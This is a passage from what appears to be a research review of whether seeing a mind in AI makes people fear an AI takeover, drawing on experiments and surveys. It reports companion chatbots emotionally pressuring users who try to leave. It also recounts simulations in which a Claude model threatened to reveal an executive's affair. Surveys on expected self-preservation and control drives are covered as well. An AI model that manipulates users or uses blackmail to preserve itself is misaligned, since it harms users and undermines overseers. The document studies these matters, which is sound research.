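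This makes experiments on warmth a poor test of the projection claim. Seeing more of a mind in a chatbot might make people warier, but its friendliness might cancel out that effect by reassuring them. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary human-likeness and kindness independently. They could compare a witty, sarcastic chatbot with a friendly one that is just as fluent, and with curt and courteous versions of an automated menu. If human-likeness itself makes people suspicious, they should be more suspicious of the friendly chatbot than of the courteous menu.

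### Studies that asked about fear or control

The experiments on chatbot design, warmth, the counsellor and exposure measured trust, liking, closeness and perceived mind. None reports a measure of fear, perceived dominance or loss of human control.

An existing experiment might have too few participants to detect an effect on takeover concern, even if researchers added a question about it. In the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, human-like design raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.3 standard deviations. If each of the two later links in the chain halved that effect, researchers would need roughly 2,500 people per version to detect the change in takeover concern reliably, about four times as many as took part.

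Other researchers have asked about a much milder loss of control, called threat to freedom, which is the feeling that a message is pressing you to think or act in a certain way. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), people felt more of this threat when a chatbot gave blunt feedback than when it was polite (*d* = 0.77). In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants discussed their beliefs with a language model labelled as either an AI or a human, and those who thought they were talking to a human felt slightly less threat (*d* = 0.26). However, feeling pressured by a chatbot is very different from fearing that humans will lose control of AI.

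Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 people who used either ChatGPT or Replika, a companion chatbot, for more than three hours a week. Replika users saw much more of a mind in their chatbot than ChatGPT users did (5.74 against 3.81) but feared it less (1.02 against 1.90). Both fear scores are low; gratitude averaged 7.80 and 6.74 on the same kind of scale. The two groups did not differ clearly in how threatening they found AI in general.

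These users had chosen their chatbots, and people who are afraid of chatbots seldom adopt one as a companion. In both groups, those who felt more similar to their chatbot tended to find AI less threatening (correlations of −0.32 for Replika and −0.25 for ChatGPT). The similarity question was about how connected they felt to the chatbot, so it may have measured affection. Experiments suggest that similarity can create a bond. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* reports that anxious people felt closer to a chatbot when it wrote as an anxious person would.

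In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) surveyed 82 Replika users and 135 people who did not use a companion chatbot, to test the common assumption that people find conscious, human-like AI threatening. In both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like thought it would do more good for their social lives (correlations of about 0.5). Perceived human-likeness can therefore go with a favourable opinion, but someone can expect a chatbot to ease their loneliness and still be afraid of it.

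Non-users were much less comfortable than users with the idea of a chatbot that really had a mind. When asked how they would feel if it had real emotions, non-users averaged 3.05 on a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable), while users averaged 5.46. Non-users also thought it would be bad if the chatbot became a living being (2.78, against 5.69 among users). Guingrich and Graziano did not ask what people thought such a being would want, so the discomfort could come from fear of its motives, pity for it or distaste.

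### Chatbots that object when users leave

Some companion chatbots express wants, most obviously when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports a test of five popular companion apps in which 37 per cent of replies to a goodbye used emotional pressure. The researchers then showed 1,137 Americans a short exchange in which a user says goodbye to an imaginary app. Each participant saw one of six replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

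| Reply to the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Neutral acknowledgement | 45.6 |
| Offer of "one more thing" before the user goes | 43.0 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 47.9 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 60.2 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 70.0 |
| A grab at the user's arm, with "No, you're not going" | 73.8 |

Participants found all five pressuring replies more manipulative than the neutral one, but only the last three, in which the chatbot was openly needy or controlling, made them significantly more likely to leave. The first two gave only a mild sign that the chatbot wanted company.

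In a live version with 1,161 people, the researchers gave similar replies after a 15-minute chat and examined some of the conversations that continued. When the chatbot described grabbing at the user's arm, 33 per cent of these users reacted negatively, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?", while 44 per cent replied politely. When the chatbot said it needed the user, one person joked that the chatbot would now stop existing.

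These reactions are not good evidence of projection, because the researchers wrote the need and the control into the messages. Participants may also have attributed the motive to the company. The researchers expected people to think about what marketers want, and asked participants whether the company deserved to be sued.

A chatbot's behavior occasionally leads a user to fear what AI may become. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), an analysis of online posts, describes a user who thought that a system had an instinct to "catalog my weaknesses". The user reasoned that if such tendencies grew with power, future systems might "use people instead of helping them". This person attributed an exploitative motive to the system and drew a conclusion about power from it, which is the last step in the chain. But the user was reacting to what the system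 appeared to be doing, and a cold, robotic program that listed a user's weaknesses could have prompted the same thought.

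## Experiments on how AI is described

People also encounter human-like cues in the words others use to describe AI. Critics worry that words like "thinks" and "decides" give readers a false picture of what the systems are. Researchers can test this worry more precisely than the effect of a robot's body, because they can change an article's wording and keep its facts the same.

### The same articles in human and neutral terms

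Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, compared human and neutral terms in articles about large language models and about recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States who had no background in computer science. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages taken from three published articles. These readers were randomly assigned one of the two topics and either human or neutral wording. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got fewer than seven out of nine questions about the articles right.

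The more neutral versions of the passages avoided verbs that people associate with humans, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also presented AI as a tool that someone uses. In one passage about language models, "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" became "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them". Readers of both versions therefore learned the unsettling fact that experts cannot fully explain these systems.

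Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace doctors and teachers, and whether humans might lose control of it. After reading, for example, they rated whether, once AI systems are advanced enough, humans "may no longer be able to turn them off." This question is much closer to concern about an AI takeover than the questions about trust and liking in most chatbot experiments. The table gives average scores for concern about losing control, on a five-point scale. The last row is for the remaining 97 participants, who read articles about the dangers of AI.

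| What people read | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human terms | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, neutral terms | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human terms | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral terms | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

The scores fell in every group, but this does not show that the articles reassured everyone, because the researchers used different questions before and after, and the earlier ones were easier to agree with. For example, one was only whether AI systems can influence people's opinions. Comparing the groups is therefore more useful. Concern fell by 0.12 points less with human terms than with neutral ones among people who read about language models, but by 0.06 points more among people who read about recommendation systems. Averaged over both topics, the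 difference was 0.03 points.

The topic of the articles mattered far more than the wording. Concern fell by about 0.7 points among people who read about recommendation systems and by about 0.35 among those who read about language models. Software that recommends films gives people little reason to think about shutdown, whatever the wording.

### How strong the evidence for no effect is

A difference close to zero can mean that wording has no effect, or that a study was too small to detect one. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to distinguish these possibilities. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same result. Suppose a friend says a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and you toss it ten times and get five heads. A fair coin gives exactly five heads in about 25 per cent of sets of ten tosses, and a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time does so in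 less than 3 per cent. The result is about nine times as likely if the coin is fair, so the Bayes factor is about 9 in favour of a fair coin.

For concern about losing control, the Bayes factor across both topics was 7.1 in favour of no effect. The researchers treated a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong, and below 3 as weak or inconclusive. The evidence likewise favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes they measured. It was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

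For one of those 12 outcomes, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for various mishaps, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. If verbs like "decide" had made readers see the software as someone who acts, we would expect them to blame it more. The Bayes factor was 7.3 in favour of no effect.

For language models alone, the evidence on losing control was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.9 in favour of no effect. This matters because the projection debate centres on chatbots, which run on language models, and few people fear that recommendation systems such as Netflix's will take over. The observed difference of 0.12 points is, by a rough calculation, a sixth of a standard deviation. If every link in the four-step chain were of medium strength, we would expect the whole chain to produce an effect of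 about that size, so the experiment can't rule one out.

A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. If your friend had claimed only that the coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time, five heads in ten tosses would hardly count against the claim. Hou and colleagues treated half a point on the five-point scale as a small but meaningful effect. When they halved the expected effect, the Bayes factor for recommendation systems and losing control fell from 4.9 to 2.6, below the threshold for moderate evidence. Their results are therefore good evidence that wording does not have a sizeable effect, but much weaker evidence against a slight one.

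A slight effect could still matter if it builds up. Participants read for less than an hour, whereas someone who follows the news may see hundreds of headlines a year about what AI "wants" or "refuses" to do. Nearly nine in ten participants had already used a chatbot, and a few pages of prose may do little to change an opinion based on experience. The articles mostly described the software as thinking, learning and understanding. A text that called it ambitious or resentful might have had a different effect.

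Hou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Inie and colleagues (2024), which also found no effect of wording. Describing AI systems in human terms did not affect how much people trusted them. Neither result shows whether human terms make readers see more of a mind in AI or infer a motive. Hou and colleagues measured opinions that might follow from such inferences, but did not ask about the inferences themselves.

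### What a warning changed

The 97 people who read about dangers were a check on whether reading can change these opinions at all. Their articles included an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. They also read the AI company Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

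These readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative, with their average score falling from 2.25 to 1.85 (a Bayes factor of over 147,000). They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe (a Bayes factor of 37). The result for their views on losing control of AI was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favour of no change.

The researchers' own check therefore showed that a single reading can change two of the opinions, but it did not show this for concern about losing control, the one that matters most here. Explicit warnings about AI systems seeking power did not clearly raise that score, so a few changed verbs could hardly be expected to, and the lack of an effect from the verbs is less informative.

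The change in questions may have hidden an effect of the warnings. All the groups started at nearly the same level and answered the same final questions, so their final scores are easier to compare. People who read the warnings finished at 3.07, and those who read about language models finished between 2.81 and 2.88. This suggests the warnings left readers more concerned than they would otherwise have been, but Hou and colleagues report no test of the difference.

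Before and after reading, participants also wrote a short description of a picture of a person talking to a chatbot. The researchers had a language model count the human terms in each description and checked a sample of its counts by hand. People used more human terms after reading the warnings. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is weak by their own thresholds. Elsewhere in the same analysis, they call a similar figure, 2.893, weak. The 2.671 may be a misprint, but as reported, the finding is only suggestive.

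If the finding is right, fear may make people more likely to describe AI in human terms, which is the reverse of the order the projection claim assumes. Kim and McGill found a weak sign of something similar when people who felt powerless remembered a slot machine as more human-like after losing. But a simpler explanation for the finding about AI is that readers may have picked up the vocabulary of the warnings, since the researchers left the wording unchanged and the articles described systems that seek power and make threats.

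When people read about language models, human wording alone did not lead them to use more human terms afterwards than neutral wording did, with a Bayes factor of 18 in favour of no difference. The result for recommendation systems was inconclusive.

### An assistant that chooses its own goals

Descriptions can also differ in what they say a system can do. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with a total of 2,702 people in the United States. The researchers varied the facts participants read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion.

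Some participants read that Corion was autonomous, or self-governing. It could turn itself on at any time, and one day it switched from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat because it had changed its goal. Others read that Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed it. The researchers also varied sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, by telling participants either that Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room or that it felt nothing.

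All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated how much of a mind Corion had and whether AI in general may harm people, including future generations. The table shows the effects on perceived harm as *d*. The figures for the last two experiments are approximate conversions from the paper's statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
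|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | None detected |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | None detected |

Autonomy raised perceived harm every time the researchers varied it, though the effect was small and was smallest in the largest experiment. Sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, possibly because the text in that experiment, unlike in the later ones, did not mention autonomy. People in Experiment 2 who read that Corion could feel also rated it 37 points higher for autonomy on a 100-point scale (*d* = 1.64). They seem to have assumed that a machine with feelings could also control itself and choose its own goals.

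In Experiments 3 and 4, Pauketat and colleagues told every participant both whether Corion was sentient and whether it was autonomous, so participants had less room to assume that a sentient AI would also be autonomous. Sentience then had no detectable effect on perceived harm. The researchers suggest that sentience alarms people when they assume it comes with autonomy, and exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 support this. They also consider another explanation, that ChatGPT had changed news coverage of AI by the time of Experiment 3.

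These results are a problem for the part of the projection claim that links perceived mind to concern. In Experiment 4, describing Corion as sentient raised ratings of its mind by almost two standard deviations, while describing it as autonomous raised them by about 0.7. If seeing more of a mind in machines made people fear them more, sentience should have increased perceived harm more than autonomy did. But the researchers detected an increase only for autonomy.

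Gray and Wegner found roughly the opposite for unease. People were more uneasy about a computer described as able to feel, but hardly more uneasy about one described as able to act independently. The two sets of results are compatible if people find machine feelings creepy and machine independence dangerous.

Pauketat and colleagues write in their abstract that autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did. Their evidence is that autonomy had an effect in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience had one in only one of three. Their meta-analysis of the four experiments does not test this directly, because it averages the effects on perceived mind, moral concern, harm and other outcomes instead of comparing the effects on harm alone. Sentience had the larger average effect (0.90 against 0.70).

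The experiments also don't show that people infer motives from autonomy, because participants read that Corion had goals of its own. Those goals were harmless, as Corion wanted only to read about the weather. Participants could become more worried without imagining that it secretly wanted power, because an assistant that switches itself on and abandons its work is hard to rely on and hard to stop, even if it is only curious. To test whether people infer a motive, researchers would have to describe what Corion can do but not what it wants, then ask participants what they think it would do next.

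More perceived harm did not lead to stricter views on policy, either. Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for banning advanced AI in any experiment. Sentience raised support in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and did not change it in Experiment 4.

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people in the United States a video of robots doing various tasks. Some viewers learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. The perceived threat to jobs, resources and safety often explained more of these differences than the perceived threat to identity did.

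People may be unable to stop a robot that can disregard commands, so viewers who found it threatening may simply have understood the description. In the android experiment, on which Złotowski and Yogeeswaran also worked, viewers were no more threatened by a plainly robotic machine when they heard that robots outperform humans. The two experiments used different videos, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that people worry more about whether a machine obeys than about how capable it is.

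### Whether people expect a smarter AI to have worse motives

Pinker, Zador and LeCun hold that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. If so, people should attribute worse intentions to an AI system they believe is more intelligent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) tested a closely related question in nine studies with 3,895 people in the United Kingdom.

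In one study, 331 people read what experts supposedly think about the future of AI. One text said AI would probably become "far more intelligent than even the most intelligent human", perhaps sooner than people think. The other said it could never become smart in the way humans are, at least in the near future. Participants then rated how far AI would support the ethical values humans agree are important, how trustworthy it would be and how dangerous it would be.

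People expected AI to be more moral if they had read that it would surpass humans than if they had read that it would not (3.20 against 2.57 on a seven-point scale). They also expected it to be more trustworthy (3.80 against 3.26), but more dangerous too (5.08 against 4.05). The difference in expected danger was the largest of the three (*d* = 0.70).

People can hold all these beliefs at once. A lorry driver may be more careful than a cyclist and still be able to do far more damage. Likewise, people can worry more about a highly intelligent AI because its mistakes would have larger consequences, or because criminals could do more with it, without thinking it means them harm. A researcher who had asked only about danger could easily have taken these answers as a sign that people expect intelligent machines to be hostile.

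Four other studies used the same questions and got consistent results for morality but mixed results for danger, as the table of average ratings shows.

| What people read about | Morality: less intelligent AI | Morality: more intelligent AI | Danger: less intelligent AI | Danger: more intelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' forecasts for AI in general | 2.57 | 3.20 | 4.05 | 5.08 |
| An AI that fails or succeeds at designing a vaccine | 2.72 | 3.65 | 4.39 | 4.07 |
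| An AI like ChatGPT, before and after a leap in intelligence | 3.22 | 3.46 | 4.06 | 4.89 |
| An autonomous AI, before and after a leap in intelligence | 2.68 | 3.12 | 3.92 | 4.81 |
| An AI that experts rate very low or extremely high in intelligence | 2.55 | 3.49 | 4.38 | 4.39 |

Participants in every study expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral. They also expected it to be clearly more dangerous in three of the studies, equally dangerous in one, and slightly less dangerous in the one about vaccines, where the AI had shown its intelligence by doing something useful. The study in the fourth row is the most relevant to takeover fears, because participants read that the system had become a real autonomous agent and was rapidly becoming superintelligent. They still expected it to be more moral than before.

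However, "moral" could mean understanding ethical rules or caring about them, and a more intelligent system might understand them better without caring about them, as an intelligent psychopath can. The forecast study's description of the less intelligent AI also said that chatbots only repeat words without understanding them. Readers may have given that AI a low score because they thought it had no values at all, which would make the more intelligent one look better by comparison.

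In their later studies, Myers and Everett addressed this ambiguity by telling participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. They then asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing which actions people consider wrong, and moral motivation, which covered concern about avoiding harm, wanting to help others and being fair. In one study, 362 people read about either an AI system or a man named Tom who went from very low intelligence to a superhuman level. Participants expected the change to improve the AI's moral motivation (*d* = 1.07), and more so than Tom's (*d* = 0.56).

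Participants expected Tom to be more dangerous after he suddenly became brilliant (*d* = 0.29). They expected the AI to be slightly less dangerous after it became brilliant, although the evidence for this decrease was weak. They considered the AI more dangerous than Tom to begin with. But if people understood machines by projecting human drives onto them, we would expect sudden brilliance to worry them for the same reasons in a machine as in a man. These participants seem to have viewed intelligence with more suspicion in the human than in the AI.

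In the last study, 365 people said directly how much they thought a leap in intelligence would change each quality. As in the forecast study, they expected the AI's moral motivation to improve and its danger to increase. However, those who expected motivation to improve more tended to expect a smaller increase in danger, after accounting for moral competence. Moral competence itself was not clearly related to expected danger. This fits the last step in the argument, that the motives people attribute to AI may affect how much they fear it, though the researchers measured both beliefs and did not vary either.

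Participants in the forecast study still expected AI to be less moral than a human, even if it became far more intelligent. They may have suspected its motives or believed that a machine would not care either way. None of the questions mentioned power, so a participant could also have imagined a kind AI that takes control for people's own good.

Myers and Everett worry about the opposite of the mistake Pinker describes. People who think that intelligence itself makes a machine good may trust a powerful system that never had safety training. More capable present-day models do tend to agree more with human moral judgements, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' work on safety training. The orthogonality thesis, on which Pinker and Bostrom agree, counts as much against inferring that an intelligent machine is good as against inferring that it wants to dominate.

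These averages describe British people who take online surveys, but Pinker's criticism is about people who fear a takeover. The average could rise because most participants expect a superintelligent machine to be kinder, even if a worried minority expects it to crave power. Researchers could check this by asking the participants who gave the highest danger ratings what they thought the AI would want.

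## Surveys of what the public expects and fears

Surveys show what people already believe about AI, whatever they have seen, read or used, while experiments test how volunteers react to a machine the researchers chose. If people fear an AI takeover because they see a human-like mind in AI, those who attribute the most human-like mind to it should, other things being equal, be the most worried.

### Perceived mind and expected harm

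The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asks Americans what they expect and fear from AI in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It recruits people to match the US adult population on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 2021 and 2023. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) examines how the answers of 2,401 people from those two years relate to one another.

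Participants rated how far current robots and AI systems can experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and be rational. The average was 46 on a 100-point scale. They also rated how much they agreed that AI may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations. The average was 4.52 out of 7, where 4 meant "no opinion", so the public leaned only slightly towards expecting harm.

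People who saw more of a mind in AI expected slightly less harm from it (a correlation of −0.15). Someone who rated AI's mind at 70 would typically score about 4.3 for expected harm, compared with about 4.8 for someone who rated it at 22. People with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise machines also expected slightly less harm (−0.10). One of the four questions used to measure that tendency was how far the average AI has intentions.

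These relationships are weak, with perceived mind accounting for only about 2 per cent of the variation in expected harm. But they are the opposite of what the projection claim predicts, and with 2,401 participants, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The mind score averages feeling and thinking, so it could hide opposite effects, for example if clever machines worry people and warm ones reassure them. The harm questions are also broad, so someone who agrees with them may be thinking of lost jobs or faked videos.

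The kind of threat also matters. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 283 Americans and measured identity threat separately from realistic threat. Those who felt more identity threat tended to see more of a mind in AI. This makes sense, because a machine can hardly challenge what makes humans special unless it seems to share some of it. However, the three identity questions had a reliability of only 0.50, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

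### Two samples with different levels of worry

In late 2024, the Sentience Institute ran the survey with its usual kind of representative sample (1,099 people) and with 1,510 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the two samples.

| | Representative sample | Prolific |
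|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind in current AI (out of 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Expected harm (out of 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Believe that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

This time, the group that saw more of a mind in AI also expected more harm, whereas in the earlier waves, individuals who saw more of a mind expected less. Both patterns can hold because the two groups differ in many other ways. Prolific users were more liberal, better educated and far more used to AI. Neither pattern alone shows whether seeing a mind in AI makes people more or less afraid.

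Given this comparison, the many studies of attitudes to AI that recruit through Prolific may understate how worried the public is.

### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the first two AIMS waves, and gave millions of people their first fluent conversation with a machine. If Melanie Mitchell is right that fluent language makes AI seem to have a survival instinct, public worry should have grown between those waves.

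Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared 93 answers from before and after the release and found statistically significant differences in nine, where chance alone would produce about five at the usual cutoff. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that perceived mind rose significantly, and also mentions a further survey wave in 2025. But the share of people who believed that sentient AI already exists hardly changed, at 16 per cent in 2021, 18 per cent in 2023 and 17 per cent in 2024.

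Worry about AI seems to have grown slightly without people seeing more of a mind in it. Expected harm rose from 4.52 in the first two waves combined to 4.72 in 2024, while perceived mind stayed about the same (46.2 and 45.6). The Sentience Institute advises caution about such trends. These figures also can't isolate the effect of talking to chatbots, because warnings from prominent scientists received wide coverage in 2023.

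Fear of an AI takeover predates fluent chatbots. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked 1,078 UK adults about eight common stories of what AI will bring, four hopeful and four fearful. The stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI will become more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight, that AI will make life easier and that it will extend life, caused more excitement than concern.

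A quarter of these people thought AI meant robots, so many may have been picturing a body when they answered. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI develops. So if Kim and McGill's findings about powerlessness apply to AI, human-like design could alarm much of the public.

### Whether machines that feel would be more dangerous

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers about machines with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from one's own point of view. The median member of the public put the chance that such machines already existed at 5 per cent, and the chance that they would exist by 2034 at 30 per cent. The median researcher gave 1 and 25 per cent.

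Participants then judged whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed and 14 per cent disagreed, compared with 46 per cent and 25 per cent of researchers.

This result supports the projection claim better than the AIMS correlations do, since most of the public does link a feeling mind with danger. The two results are compatible because people who see a mind in today's AI may be relaxed about it and still expect a machine with real feelings to be riskier than one without.

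It is less clear why they expect this. Three-quarters of the public thought that AI without subjective experience could accumulate vast wealth as well as a skilled human, and 61 per cent thought the same about running a political campaign. Most people evidently don't regard feelings as necessary for acquiring money or influence, which is evidence against the explanation that they think feelings would make a machine more capable.

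They may instead think that a machine with feelings would have wants of its own, as the projection claim requires. Or they may assume, like people who read about Corion in the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, that a machine with feelings would also be autonomous, and so harder to control. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, only a third of the public thought that an AI system should be free to act without being under the control of others, even if they were confident that it had subjective experience, and half disagreed.

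Neither the public nor the researchers reached a consensus on whether AI with subjective experience would behave more morally towards humanity. If people generally expected feelings to make AI seek power, we might expect most of them to reject the idea that it would behave better. Someone can also expect such AI to be both kinder and more dangerous, because a machine that can feel compassion might also feel resentment.

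Technical knowledge could explain the gap between the public and the researchers, but there are other possible explanations. People who build AI for a living may be more optimistic about it to begin with. Only 6 per cent of the invited researchers took part, and they may not be typical. The public sample came from Prolific, and a more representative one might have been more worried.

### Why some people reject the risk of extinction

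Anthis and colleagues reported that 48 per cent of AIMS respondents in 2023 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The share who really believe this is probably lower. The 2026 AIMS report leaves out people who chose "no opinion" when it gives percentages for agreement. If the extinction figure also leaves them out, and one person in five had no opinion, then 38 per cent of all respondents agreed. People can also agree without having a takeover in mind, since AI could contribute to extinction by helping someone design a virus.

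In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed, according to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities then asked another 1,101 people to explain their answers and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. A reply could fit several categories.

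| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

The 5 per cent who thought AI incapable of harm were about 17 people. Some of them followed the four-step chain in reverse, reasoning that AI has no mind and so has no motive or poses no danger. One thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion, and another saw no great problem because AI can't be conscious. If a chatbot persuaded these people that it had feelings, they would have less reason to think AI harmless.

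These respondents overlook instrumental power-seeking, which doesn't require emotions. Their reasoning also suggests that perceived mind and concern about takeover are linked for some people, though perhaps not for many. Even among those who rejected the statement, seven times as many said other problems were more important.

The roughly 30 people who expected humans to stay in control often said that a machine does only what its programmers tell it to do. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this mechanomorphism. One respondent reasoned that companies must be able to control what AI does because they already filter out illegal and sexual content. About ten people blamed films or other fiction for the fear of AI. This is close to the projection argument, although a person can pick up a fear from a film without projecting anything of their own.

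Rethink Priorities did not sort the explanations of people who agreed with the statement, the group the projection claim is about. People's stated reasons may also be rationalisations. Someone who finds a talking robot sinister because of its face may not know that this is the cause, and is unlikely to write it.

### Experts who have not heard the arguments

Some critics would expect fear of AI to fade as people learn how the technology works. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the standard ideas in AI safety. In a table of familiarity ratings, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (The abstract gives a figure that doesn't fit with this one, that only 21 per cent had heard of it at all.)

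Familiarity may increase concern, but worried people also have more reason to read about the risks. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, whose members would be both concerned and well read. About one in ten of the people Field contacted took part.

In Field's survey, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. 37 per cent agreed with another statement, that future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own.

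If the same people answered both sets of questions, at least 14 per cent of the experts expected these drives to emerge and knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, since the two groups, 51 and 63 per cent, add up to 114 per cent. Some may have worked out the argument without knowing its name. Others may have relied on an intuition about intelligent beings, as Pinker suspects.

The contrast between safety researchers and other academics is more awkward for Pinker's view. The table shows their average agreement on a five-point scale.

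| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 |

Safety researchers were far more worried than the academics, but only slightly more likely to expect drives for survival and control. The two groups disagreed much more about whether people could switch off a misbehaving system than about these drives. If worried experts differed from the others mainly because they projected human drives onto machines, we would expect the largest gap on the statement about drives. But at most about ten safety researchers took part, so their averages are rough.

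### What the questions leave out

Public surveys often report high levels of concern, but their questions seldom mention what AI might want.

| Who answered | What they judged | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults (Anthis and colleagues) | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 48% |
| US adults (Rethink Priorities) | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 59% |
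| US adults (Dreksler and colleagues) | AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it | 59% |
| AI experts (Field) | Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| AI experts (Field) | Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |

Only the last of these statements mentions a motive, and it is ambiguous, because "drive" could mean a craving for power or a tendency in Omohundro's sense. The statement also combines survival with control, although a system could try to stay switched on without wanting control.

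Anthis and colleagues came closer to measuring perceived motives by asking people to rate large language models on qualities that included seeking power. But a person might give a high rating because a model seems to seek power or because its maker does.

A survey could separate these beliefs by asking half of its respondents whether advanced AI would want power for its own sake, and the other half whether it would take control if that helped it finish a task. If seeing more of a mind in AI leads people to project a drive for dominance onto it, respondents who see more of a mind in AI should be more likely to agree, and this link should be much stronger in the first half than in the second.

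### Why a correlation cannot show what causes the fear

Even if surveys asked better questions, a link between perceived mind and fear could have a cause outside the four-step chain. Films could be one such cause, because they often show machines that are both conscious and murderous. Someone who grew up with *The Terminator* may have learned from the same scenes that machines can have minds and that they are dangerous. Perceived mind and fear would then rise together, though neither caused the other. News coverage could have the same effect when an article describes a model in human terms and also quotes a warning about it.

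Knowing more about AI could make people either more or less worried about it. An engineer who knows how a language model produces text may see less of a mind in it and be calmer about it, while a researcher who has studied how training goes wrong may see no mind in it and be very worried.

In the AIMS survey, people who saw more of a mind in AI expected slightly less harm from it (a correlation of −0.15). A rough check suggests that exposure to AI explains little of this. Participants reported how often they interact with AI and how often they read or watch anything about it, including films and news. Those with more exposure saw more of a mind in AI (0.40) and expected slightly less harm (−0.08), but adjusting for exposure only changes the correlation between perceived mind and expected harm to about −0.13. The check is rough because the exposure measure combines watching horror films, reading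 the news and working with ChatGPT, which could have opposite effects.

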